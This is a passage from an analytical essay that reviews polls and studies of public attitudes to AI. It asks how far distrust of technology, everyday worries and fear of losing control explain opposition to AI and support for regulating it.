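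Views of AI barely changed between the two surveys. In one, 29% thought its effects on society had been positive, and in the April survey 32% thought they would be. People seem to have a fairly settled opinion of AI, while their opinion of "technology" depends on which technology they have just been thinking about. This could explain some of the apparent connection between the two opinions in other polls, because someone who has just answered ten questions about AI will probably think of AI when asked about technology.

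### An experiment with news stories

Polls like these can't rule out that people rate AI badly because they associate it with something else, such as the companies that make it. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested reactions more directly. In spring 2024 they randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read three short texts, about language, medicine and dating, that all described either advances in AI or scientific advances that did not involve AI. After each text, people rated their trust in the advance on a five-point scale.

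This is useful because random assignment should put about the same number of people like Joan in each group. If general distrust were the only factor, the two groups would show about the same trust.

People trusted the AI advances less in all three subjects, by 0.23 SD in medicine, 0.75 SD in language and 1.22 SD in dating. For comparison, the public and the AI students differed by about half an SD on the techno-scepticism scale.

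The two larger gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the texts were not equivalent. For language, the AI group read about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the other group read about how babies learn language through rhythm. For dating, the AI group read about Replika, a chatbot that people can have a romance with, while the other group read about the brain chemistry of love. A language model might take people's jobs, and people have to decide whether to let a chatbot into their lives, but findings about babies and brain chemistry don't raise these concerns. These comparisons show that people trust a finding about nature more than a product, which would probably also be true if the product were a new kind of dating website.

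Only the medical texts compared one invention with another. One described an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images, and the other described an mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer that had not yet reached patients. This pair had the smallest gap, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it was still too large to be due to chance. Some people may have rated the mRNA treatment lower because of the disputes over mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, so a less controversial treatment might have produced a larger gap.

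The medical gap also came almost entirely from women. Women trusted the AI algorithm about 0.35 SD less than the mRNA treatment, while men trusted the two about equally. Women are also less positive about technology in general. In the YouGov survey from early 2026, 40% of them thought its effects on society had been positive, compared with 57% of men. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the women who disliked the algorithm also distrust technology, since each person saw only one set of texts.

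Nikolova and Angrisani also tried to explain the gaps using people's ratings of their fear, their excitement, the likely benefit to humanity and their own understanding. In medicine, these four ratings accounted for about 90% of the gap. Excitement mattered most and fear hardly at all, so people were less excited about the algorithm rather than more afraid of it. For language, fear mattered most, but the four ratings combined explained less than half of the gap. People gave all these ratings straight after reading the same text, so somebody who disliked it may have answered every question unfavourably.

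### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than many other publics, so a theory based only on them may not apply elsewhere. For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country. They asked how afraid people were, from 0 to 100, of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53.

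A 2020 survey that the study cites found a sharper contrast, with 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians. But India's place at the top doesn't fit a simple divide between a West that fears AI and an Asia that welcomes it.

The differences between countries are larger than chance would produce. Dong and colleagues checked this by building 20 imaginary countries from people drawn at random from the whole sample. The variance in average fear was at most 4.2 between the imaginary countries and at least 13.2 between the real ones. Some of the variation between real countries may still come from how people answer surveys, since people in some countries choose high numbers more readily on any scale.

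Dong and colleagues found no significant link between fear of AI and national income for any of the six occupations. If fear of AI were part of a general unease about science and technology, we would expect people in richer countries to be more afraid of AI, because Nisbet and Nisbet found that they tend to be less optimistic about science. Dong and colleagues also found no significant link between fear of AI and religiosity, the rule of law or a country's progress in AI. With only 20 countries, though, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

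### A machine in a human job

The study also proposes that AI might frighten people in a way that earlier technologies did not, because it can do jobs that only humans used to do. People therefore judge it by the standards they apply to humans, such as the sincerity they expect of a doctor. Nuclear power frightened people because an accident or misuse could be catastrophic, while genetically modified food raised worries about safety, and 5G mobile networks raised worries about privacy and control.

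Dong and colleagues tested whether people fear AI less in an occupation when they think it could have the traits the job needs. They asked people how much of eight traits, including warmth, fairness and sincerity, each occupation needs and how much of each AI could have at its full potential, then counted the traits on which AI met the requirement. In their model, each matched trait lowers fear by about one point out of 100. Someone who thinks AI could meet a doctor's requirements on five traits would therefore be only about four points less afraid of an AI doctor than someone who thinks it could meet them on one.

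The model explains only 0.4% of the variation in individuals' fear, but 40% of the variation in average fear across combinations of country and occupation, because averaging cancels out most of the personal differences. It could therefore help a government guess whether its citizens will accept AI care workers more readily than AI managers, but it would be nearly useless for guessing what any one person thinks.

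The ranking of occupations is perhaps the more telling result. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists the least or second least feared in 17. Someone who simply distrusted technology would have no particular reason to fear an AI judge more than an AI journalist. The trait model underestimates the fear of AI judges, so something else must be adding to it, perhaps the power a judge has over people who can't walk away.

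The study asked respondents to rate their fear only of AI, so its contrast with nuclear power and 5G comes from earlier research rather than a direct comparison. It also did not measure mistrust of science, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show how much of the fear of AI would remain after accounting for that mistrust. The theory fits a patient's wish for a doctor with feelings better than it fits Martin's fear of a system that nobody can stop. Martin's fear has little to do with warmth or sincerity and looks much more like the old fear of nuclear power.

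## Separating worry about advanced AI from worry about AI in daily life

A poll that asks only whether people worry about AI counts Martin's fear of an unstoppable system together with every other complaint. In March 2026, 80% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Interviewers asked how concerned people were "about AI" without naming any particular harm.

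Worry about everyday harms, rather than superintelligence, could account for nearly all of that "concerned" share. In the same poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, and 64% expected it to do more harm than good in education. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from the following month in which 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy.

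Worrying more about society than about oneself does not by itself indicate concern about advanced AI, because people worry this way even over ordinary harms such as job loss. In the March poll, 70% expected fewer jobs for people in general, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

A change in the general figure is just as hard to interpret. In 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the July report on its survey with Bentley University. The share fell to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Warnings about runaway AI or worry about jobs might have caused the rise. The jobs explanation has slightly more support, because the share who think AI does more harm than good rose most among adults under 30 (by 11 points), and that group also had the largest rise in the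 share expecting job losses.

In September 2026, after public warnings about rogue AI agents, the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated its question about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives. It found that 53% expected more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. Either the question mostly measures worry about everyday harms, or the warnings had little effect on anyone.

### Questions that name the danger

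Pollsters can ask about human extinction directly, but the results depend heavily on exactly what they ask. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 adults from mid-September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute as a benchmark.

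| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023, in Kestin and Soares | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | 70% agreed |
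| Politico, September 2026, in The Blaze | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Jain, June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The first two questions are much easier to agree with than the last. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can be concerned about it and want governments to give it priority, but can't call it likely. Politico's results can also be reported in very different ways. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* counts everyone who chose at least "moderate". Without the moderate group, the figure is 37%.

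Even a question about large-scale danger can mix the two kinds of worry. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 American adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and 63% said yes (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). The question's two examples were developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Martin fears the first, but the second is a crime that a victim might report to the local police.

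A forced choice separates the worries better. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So roughly a third of Americans put something like loss of control first. The 52% will include some people who fear engineered plagues, so 33% probably understates how many share one of Martin's two fears. But it may also be an overestimate, since people who had to pick one weren't necessarily very worried about either.

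### Why people who fear extinction rank other issues higher

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody has raised it. The standard test is Gallup's open-ended question about the "most important problem facing this country today". In February 2026, 29% named government or political leadership and 20% named immigration, according to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*. The economy (11%) and inflation (8%) came next. National unity, the courts and elections followed with 5% to 7% each, according to *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026). AI was not among these leading answers.

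In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and also ranked AI as a top issue. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everybody else (4 out of 73). With rounding, the two groups may not differ at all.

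The overlap also shows that about two thirds of the voters who ranked AI near the top did not think extinction likely. They were presumably thinking of jobs, data centres or their children. A politician who saw AI rising in voters' priorities and concluded that they wanted protection from superintelligence would be wrong about most of them.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think people who expect extinction don't treat it as a priority because the danger stays theoretical until they see it in their own lives. They think a crisis could change opinion quickly, and they compare the issue with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. One result from their own poll fits this idea, as voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which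 already have the most exposure to AI.

The two questions also require different amounts of commitment. People can agree that extinction is likely without giving up any other opinion, whereas someone who names AI as a top-two issue has to leave out another, such as rent or immigration. Some people may choose the most alarming answer just to show that they dislike AI. Others may believe it but think nothing can be done. In the Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times republished, the Minnesota truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* also said he had no way of controlling where AI goes.

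Putting AI on the list changes the result a great deal. Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears first included questions specifically about AI in April 2026, and two AI fears entered the top ten. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey from Gazzetta.gr, puts the fear that AI will harm politics third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war, with 51.9% of the 1,221 respondents afraid or very afraid. The fear that AI will harm the economy came seventh. Respondents could report any number of fears, so this ranking doesn't contradict the 6%, but neither of the two AI fears is about losing control of it.

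These salience figures come from February and June 2026, before the September warnings that prompted new polls. AI may matter more to people now, and asking the open-ended question again would show whether it does.

### Sixteen worries about AI, rated side by side

Ranking AI against other problems shows how much it matters to people, but not which of their worries about AI are strongest. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study that compared those worries. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

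Misinformation came first, followed by scams, surveillance by authoritarian governments, and job losses. Superintelligence came thirteenth, ahead only of low-quality AI content, relationships with chatbots, and the possible suffering of AI systems. The study defined superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation. Many of the middle ranks were close enough that another sample could reorder them, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve. The average rating for superintelligence was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

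Another item, people handing over more and more control to AI, came seventh. It sounds like the passive loss of control that worries some safety researchers, but Joan would give it a 4, because the longer description that half the participants read gives the example of people glued to their phones, watching whatever an algorithm picks.

People who worried about one of the 16 things tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation in answers. Travis M. concludes that people have an overall level of concern about AI. But as with the techno-scepticism scale, high answers always counted in the same direction, so some of that shared variation probably comes from people who choose high answers out of habit.

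The shared half makes it harder to accept the claim in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are "two distinct channels of opposition". They may be distinct, but complaints with quite different reasons can still come mostly from the same people. The Clearer Thinking study didn't ask about data centres.

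It does suggest a way to find people like Martin in the data, which is to subtract each person's average rating from their rating of superintelligence. Suppose Joan and Martin both rate superintelligence 4. Joan dislikes nearly everything on the list and averages 3.5, so her adjusted score is 0.5. Martin is relaxed about most of it and averages 1.5, so his is 2.5. The method is imperfect because the scale stops at 4, so someone who is extremely worried about everything can't rate one worry above the rest. A low adjusted score also doesn't make Joan's fear any less real, because the score measures only how far her rating of superintelligence exceeds her average.

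### "Too fast" and "under human control"

The AP-NORC poll of October 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, also asked what the government should make a priority. Keeping AI under human control is the central aim of AI safety advocacy, and about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important, the Los Angeles Times reports. About as many thought it highly important to protect the country's workers. Respondents could call both important without choosing between them, so the poll doesn't show which they would put first.

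"Human control" also has an everyday meaning: a person makes the decisions. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% were unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor. Asked to suppose that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both the tool and a human to read them. People who answered that way would naturally tell a pollster that AI should stay under human control. They could mean that they want a doctor involved in their care or a human at the till, while an AI safety researcher means that engineers must be able to correct or shut down a system that resists them.

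"Too fast" is ambiguous in the same way. It could refer to chatbots arriving in schools, data centres being built in a county, or laboratories training more capable models. A law that halted all new model training would satisfy Martin, but companies could keep putting existing models into workplaces for years, and the truck driver might notice no change.

The share who say AI is advancing "too fast" also varies between polls. It was 63% in February 2026, with 16% not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, a YouGov (2026) poll found 71%, but a Politico poll found only 44%, according to Alberto's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (2026). Opinion can't have moved 27 points in a few weeks, so the gap must come from the questions, the answer options or the people polled.

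Three polls from September 2026 show how much support for stopping AI depends on the wording of the question. Very few people in the CBS News survey wanted to stop AI completely. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted to slow down. In Politico's survey, 48% favoured pausing development and 31% favoured continuing. These results are compatible, since a temporary halt with a stated reason is much easier to support than a permanent one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

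Pollsters can also sway answers by attaching a reason to each option. A Fox News poll in December 2025 offered a choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, which probably reflects the appeal of the word "careful" as much as anything else. Gallup combined two subjects in one answer when it asked about keeping rules for "AI safety and data security", even if that meant slower development. A respondent who cares only about her bank details would choose the same option as Martin.

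### A better pair of questions

A pollster could neutrally reword two of the follow-up questions that distinguished Joan from Martin. One is about today's AI and the other is about future AI, with each worded to exclude the worry covered by the other.

- **Question A:** "Suppose AI never became more capable than it is today. Should companies bring it into workplaces, schools and homes faster than now, at the present pace or more slowly, or are you not sure?"
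- **Question B:** "Some companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Suppose that anyone who lost a job to it kept their full income, and that it kept personal data private. Should companies build it faster than now, at the present pace or more slowly, or are you not sure?"

Neither question mentions safety or danger, and neither asks people to agree with a statement. The pollster should ask them in random order, because the first answer may influence the second.

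| "More slowly" in answer to | Likely reason | Who might answer this way |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Concern about AI in daily life | The truck driver, if pay is his main worry |
| B only | Concern about advanced AI | Martin |
| Both | Both concerns, or general distrust of technology | Joan |
| Neither | Little concern, or a concern with something other than speed | Someone who only wants companies to pay artists |

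Suppose that 64 of every 100 people say AI is developing too fast. Asked separately about AI in daily life and advanced AI, 30 of them answer "more slowly" only for AI in daily life, 10 only for advanced AI, and 24 for both. (These numbers are invented.) A campaign for a law covering only the most capable future systems could then count on at most 34 of these people, about half of the 64. A campaign to keep chatbots out of primary schools could hope for 54.

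The third row still groups Joan with somebody who has thought hard about AI and worries about both its present and its future. A third question, asked in the same form about a technology like gene therapy or delivery drones, would help to tell them apart. The main weakness of the first two questions is that people may not accept what they are asked to suppose. The truck driver might not believe that anyone would keep paying him, or he might like driving, and so answer "more slowly" to B for a reason unrelated to loss of control.

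### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

Some critics of AI safety advocacy argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

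Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation, and the positive correlations in the Clearer Thinking study point the same way. But both studies let people be concerned about everything at once. Crowding out would be more likely to appear where space or time is limited, as when people can name only their top two issues, or on a newspaper's front page or a legislature's timetable. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore evidence against the critics' claim about individual worry, but the claim that extinction takes up too much of lawmakers' time needs different evidence.

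### Whether hearing the arguments changes people's minds

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the case that he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, asking each time for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

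Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median's rise from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band looks larger, but a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a full 20-point band. Most respondents (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered it.

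This audience was very unusual. People chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% average among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. Some of the difference is probably because the researchers' question didn't include the condition about companies proceeding unimpeded. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so that figure had little room to rise.

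The design has other weaknesses. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because the talk didn't convince them, the average rise is too high. The researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event. By then, people whose views had changed might have realised, after an hour on the subject, how little they knew before, and so put themselves in the "a little" group. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, though the paper sets out many of its own limits.

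The Clearer Thinking study tested something closer to what most of the public will encounter. Half of its participants read a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the other half read a longer description. The longer description of superintelligence ended with a warning that it could mean the end of all life on earth. People who read the longer descriptions had an average concern across the 16 worries only 0.14 points higher on the 0–4 scale, a difference that could easily be chance. With about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

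An hour with an articulate speaker may persuade people more than a few paragraphs do. But the two studies also measured different things. People at Harvard estimated a probability, while the online participants rated how concerned they were. Jain's voters show that estimated probability and concern can differ widely. A newcomer who leaves a lecture thinking extinction is 12 points more likely may still put rent and immigration ahead of it. Kestin and Soares didn't ask the audience to rank AI against other national problems.

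## Statistical tests of how far distrust of technology explains opposition to AI

Averages can't show whether the people who distrust technology are the same people who oppose AI, so researchers have to check whether individuals who rate technology low also rate AI low. Several studies have done this, and all of them found some connection, though it is moderate and doesn't show up reliably everywhere. The studies also suggest that disliking AI is different from wanting governments to regulate it.

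### How well optimism about technology predicts views of AI

The largest test is *Conditional Values*, an October 2026 preprint that analyses the World Values Survey answers of 40,960 people in 24 countries. The researchers relied heavily on AI tools to help choose methods, write code and draft the text. Ordinary scripts computed the results, and the researchers have published their code, but the paper has not yet been peer reviewed, so mistakes are more likely to remain.

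Among survey respondents who took a side on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% said good. About 7,000 people took no side, two thirds of them because they had not heard of AI, and the main analysis leaves them out.

The researchers trained a computer program to predict favourable views of AI from combinations of 287 other facts about each respondent, from age and schooling to views on religion, immigration and bribery. The program used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it. The researchers then tested it by having it predict the views of people whose answers it had not learned from.

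The researchers scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve). If the program is given random pairs of people, one who thinks AI is good for humanity and one who thinks it is bad, the AUC is the share of pairs in which it correctly identifies which is which. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. This program scored 0.769.

Science-and-technology optimism was by far the most useful of the 287 facts. When the researchers built a separate model for each country and repeated the process ten times, optimism was among the ten most useful facts at least once in all 24 countries, and at least half the time in 20. The respondent's gender, the next most consistent fact, did so in only five.

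Yet removing the optimism question lowered the score only from 0.769 to 0.747, which means the program got 747 of every 1,000 pairs right instead of 769. Random guessing would get about 500 right, so the program kept about 92% of its advantage over chance (247 of 269 pairs).

Optimism about technology may account for more than 8% of what can be predicted, because removing a question measures only what it adds to all the others. A doctor who knows a patient's shoe size, age and sex can guess his weight nearly as well without his height, although height is strongly linked to weight. Similarly, the other 286 facts contain much of the information in the optimism question. A model using only the optimism question would show how well that question predicts views of AI by itself, but the study's comparison does not include one. The 0.022 drop is therefore a lower limit on how much distrust of technology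 matters for views of AI, and the upper limit is unknown.

The score of 0.769 means that even with 287 facts about each person, the program got almost a quarter of pairs wrong. Much of what people think about AI evidently depends on things that a general survey of values doesn't record, such as what they have heard about AI or whether it has affected their work.

### The size of the link

An AUC measures how well a program sorts people, but not how much views of AI change with optimism. The researchers estimated this with regression, which fits an equation that predicts one answer from several others. The equation estimates how much difference each of these makes among people who are alike on the rest.

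One study first sorted respondents into 11 groups with similar values and circumstances, without looking at their views of AI. In nine of the groups, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science and technology were between 4.7 and 16.6 percentage points more likely to think AI is good for humanity. In the other two groups, the difference was smaller and too uncertain to rely on. These estimates control for ten other attitudes, including trust in institutions and openness to outsiders.

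The strongest link was in a secular, socially liberal group with many Canadians and Swedes. In this group, 54% thought AI good for humanity, slightly below the overall average. The group with the most favourable view of AI (62%) was also secular and liberal about private life, but had less confidence in institutions. Group membership barely predicts a person's view of AI. Differences between group averages account for only 0.7% of the variation in individual answers, so nearly all the disagreement is among people with broadly similar values.

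Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found a modest link in a different survey, of 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Respondents placed themselves on a 7-point scale between the view that science lets us overcome almost any problem and the view, close to Joan's, that it replaces old problems with new ones. They also rated their concern about eight possible effects of AI, including fake photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, robot carers and losing one's job, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

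After controlling for gender, education, income and several other factors, each extra point of trust in science was associated with a concern score about 0.17 points lower. The most and least trusting people are six points apart on the trust scale, so their concern scores would differ by about one point. The average concern score was 4.45, so someone with complete trust in science would probably still be somewhat or moderately concerned about AI. Women scored 0.27 points higher on concern than men, about the same as the difference between people 1.5 points apart in trust in science.

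The management scholar Tingting He makes a much stronger claim in *It's not the AI, it's us* (2025). The paper uses a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults from November 2021. It sorts the respondents into three groups, named the Skeptics, the Cautious and the Optimists, by how excited or concerned they were about six uses of AI and six possible ways to enhance human abilities. The sorting method, k-means clustering, puts each person in the group whose average answers are closest to their own.

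Skeptics were the most negative about facial recognition, driverless cars, brain chips, gene editing and robotic exoskeletons, as well as about science and technology in general. Optimists were the least negative about every one of these, and the Cautious were in between. The study concludes that resistance to new technology comes more from people's predispositions than from the features of the technology.

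The order is consistent, but the gaps vary enormously. The published test statistics make it possible to work out how much of the variation in answers each grouping accounts for:

| Question | Variation that the three groups account for |
|---|---|
| More concerned or more excited about AI | 29% |
| Driverless cars | 19% |
| Gene editing | 13% |
| Technology in general | 11% |
| Science in general | 8% |
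| Facial recognition | Under 2% |

With thousands of respondents, even tiny differences between groups can put them in the same order on every question. The groups differ more than ten times as much on driverless cars as on facial recognition, but the two gaps should be about equal if people's predispositions mattered more than the technology. The groups differ most on AI, but that is expected because the study used answers about AI to form them. The consistent order is still good evidence that some people are warier than others across many technologies. However, the three groups leave nine tenths of the variation in views of technology in general unexplained, so they are a rough description of people rather than a set of types.

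### Countries where the link disappears

*Conditional Values* also sorted the 24 countries into groups by their residents' values, again without using the AI question. The link between optimism and views of AI differed sharply among the three groups.

| Group of countries | Examples | Think AI good for humanity | Change per SD of optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular (10 countries) | United States, Japan, Sweden | 61% | 14.3 points |
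| Mixed (10 countries) | Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru | 57% | 8.0 points |
| Religious and traditional (4 countries) | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 66% | No reliable link |

In the secular group, optimism about technology strongly predicts whether someone thinks AI is good for humanity, but it does not determine it. If a person with average optimism has a 61% chance of thinking so, an otherwise identical person has about a 75% chance if they are one standard deviation more optimistic, and about a 47% chance if they are one standard deviation less optimistic. These are linear estimates, which slightly overstate the effect of changes this large. Almost half of the people who are fairly pessimistic about technology therefore still expect AI to do good, while about a quarter of the enthusiasts expect it to do harm.

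The religious and traditional countries are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that distrust of technology explains views of AI. Their residents were the least optimistic about science and technology, yet they had the most favourable view of AI. Within these countries, the estimated slope was slightly negative, but the true slope could be zero or somewhat positive.

Some of this may come from who answered. Many people in Indonesia and Egypt had not heard of AI, so those who gave an opinion may have been unusually well informed, and perhaps unusually keen. The questions may also not mean the same thing in every language. Even so, the researchers found a similar problem with a different method. When they trained their program on 23 countries and used it to predict views in the remaining one, it scored 0.654 on average but below 0.55, little better than chance, in all four of these countries,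 so what predicts views of AI in Sweden or the United States can't be assumed to predict them in Egypt.

### Disliking AI and wanting to regulate it

AI safety advocates care more about whether people would support rules for AI than whether they like it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about both in surveys in 2021, before ChatGPT. They asked 3,524 American adults how much they agreed that AI should be used, that it should be "carefully managed", and that the government should regulate it.

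The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model. In this method, the analyst draws arrows to show which of the things measured might influence which others, and a computer finds the arrow strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data. In this model, arrows ran from people's personal characteristics and values to how much benefit they expected from AI, and from all of these to their views on using and governing it. The values included the techno-scepticism scale, individualism, egalitarianism (a preference for more equality between groups) and general aversion to risk.

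Techno-sceptical people were less supportive of using AI, as one would expect. To see how much the values mattered overall, the researchers refitted the model without the arrows from all four of them. The share of variation in people's answers that the model could explain changed as follows:

| View | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be used | 47% | 46% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
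| The government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

The first row seems to imply that values have nothing to do with support for using AI. But the smaller model still included how much benefit people expected from AI, and the values affect that too. Without them, the model explained 13% of the variation in expected personal benefit instead of 27%. Joan's distrust of technology makes her expect little good from AI, and somebody who expects little good from AI doesn't want people to use it. Once the model knows what she expects, her distrust adds hardly anything. (The researchers also warned that the figures for support for use may be unreliable, because the model fitted that question oddly.)

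Expected benefit matters much less for careful management and regulation, so the values make a visible difference there. But the drop comes from all four values combined, and the table doesn't separate out the share due to techno-scepticism. The researchers thought support for governing AI mainly reflected people's views of regulation in general, such as their political orientation and individualism.

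The results for particular groups fit that reading. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit from AI and were less willing to see it used, but they were also less willing to have the government regulate it. People who lived in cities, earned more or did analytical work were more supportive of both AI and rules for it. In 2021, a campaigner for AI regulation was therefore unlikely to find the most support among the people who liked AI least.

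The AI students in the same study provide a second check. They were about half an SD less techno-sceptical than the public, and their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale. Yet the two groups supported government regulation almost equally (a difference of 0.02 points), and the students were somewhat keener on careful management. If distrust of technology drove the demand for regulation, the students should have wanted much less of it. The students were also younger, richer, more liberal and 81% male, and any of these differences could have raised their support for regulation. Even so, the comparison shows that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to oversee it.

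The survey also found that egalitarians and people with a general aversion to risk were more supportive of AI, although earlier research had found both groups more sceptical of most other new technologies. The researchers concluded that aversion to risk and distrust of technology are largely separate traits.

All this evidence is from before the public had used a chatbot and before conservative groups critical of AI, such as Humans First, had formed. The link between conservatism and opposition to regulation may have weakened or reversed since.

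A study of 1,350 people that Zilinsky and Zeitzoff report in DC Journal seems to point the other way. Attitudes to technology predicted views on regulating AI and breaking up big technology companies better than party did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their measure of attitudes to technology includes pessimism about AI and so overlaps with the views it is used to predict. Party was also a weak predictor to compare against. When Palm and colleagues tested Republican and Democratic identity separately in their survey, neither had a clear link with any of their four measures of opinion on AI.

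Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's measure also helped predict support for brain implants, self-driving cars and police use of facial recognition. This is better evidence of a general attitude, because people could judge these specific technologies on their merits, although two of them depend on AI.

Wanting caution is also different from opposing AI. Palm and colleagues asked people whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, an idea known as the precautionary principle. Each point of agreement was associated with 0.22 points more concern about AI, but only 0.07 points less support for developing it further. That makes a difference in support of about 0.4 points between people at opposite ends of a seven-point agreement scale.

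The question mentions AI, so it can't measure distrust of technology in general, and its statement is easy to agree with. Still, the pattern fits Martin better than Joan, because he would insist that scientists understand the problems first and would be delighted if they did.

### Whether fear of a machine revolt is just technophobia

None of the results so far isolates fear of losing control of AI. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) comes closest. The two researchers, at Sakarya University in Turkey, surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024. Their 63 questions came from existing scales, two of which are relevant here. One measured technophobia, with statements such as "I avoid new technologies whenever possible". The other measured what they call fear of a cybernetic revolt, with statements such as "AI may one day act against human control".

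The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike and treats each group as a sign of one underlying attitude. Questions about fear of a machine revolt and questions about technophobia fell into separate groups, among nine in all. They should have formed a single group if fear of a revolt were simply technophobia. The researchers found the nine groups in the answers of 806 people, then confirmed that the same structure fitted the answers of the other 345.

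This is the most direct evidence that the two fears are distinct, but it is weaker than it looks. The three questions about revolt are probably very similar, and people tend to answer similar questions alike whatever they believe. Two groups of questions can also be distinct and still have correlated scores, just as height and weight are different things but taller people tend to be heavier. The correlation between the two scores is the important figure, and the article's main text does not single it out. The text lists the notable correlations between the nine scores, down to about 0.36, and this pair is not among them. That suggests a weak link, though perhaps not zero.

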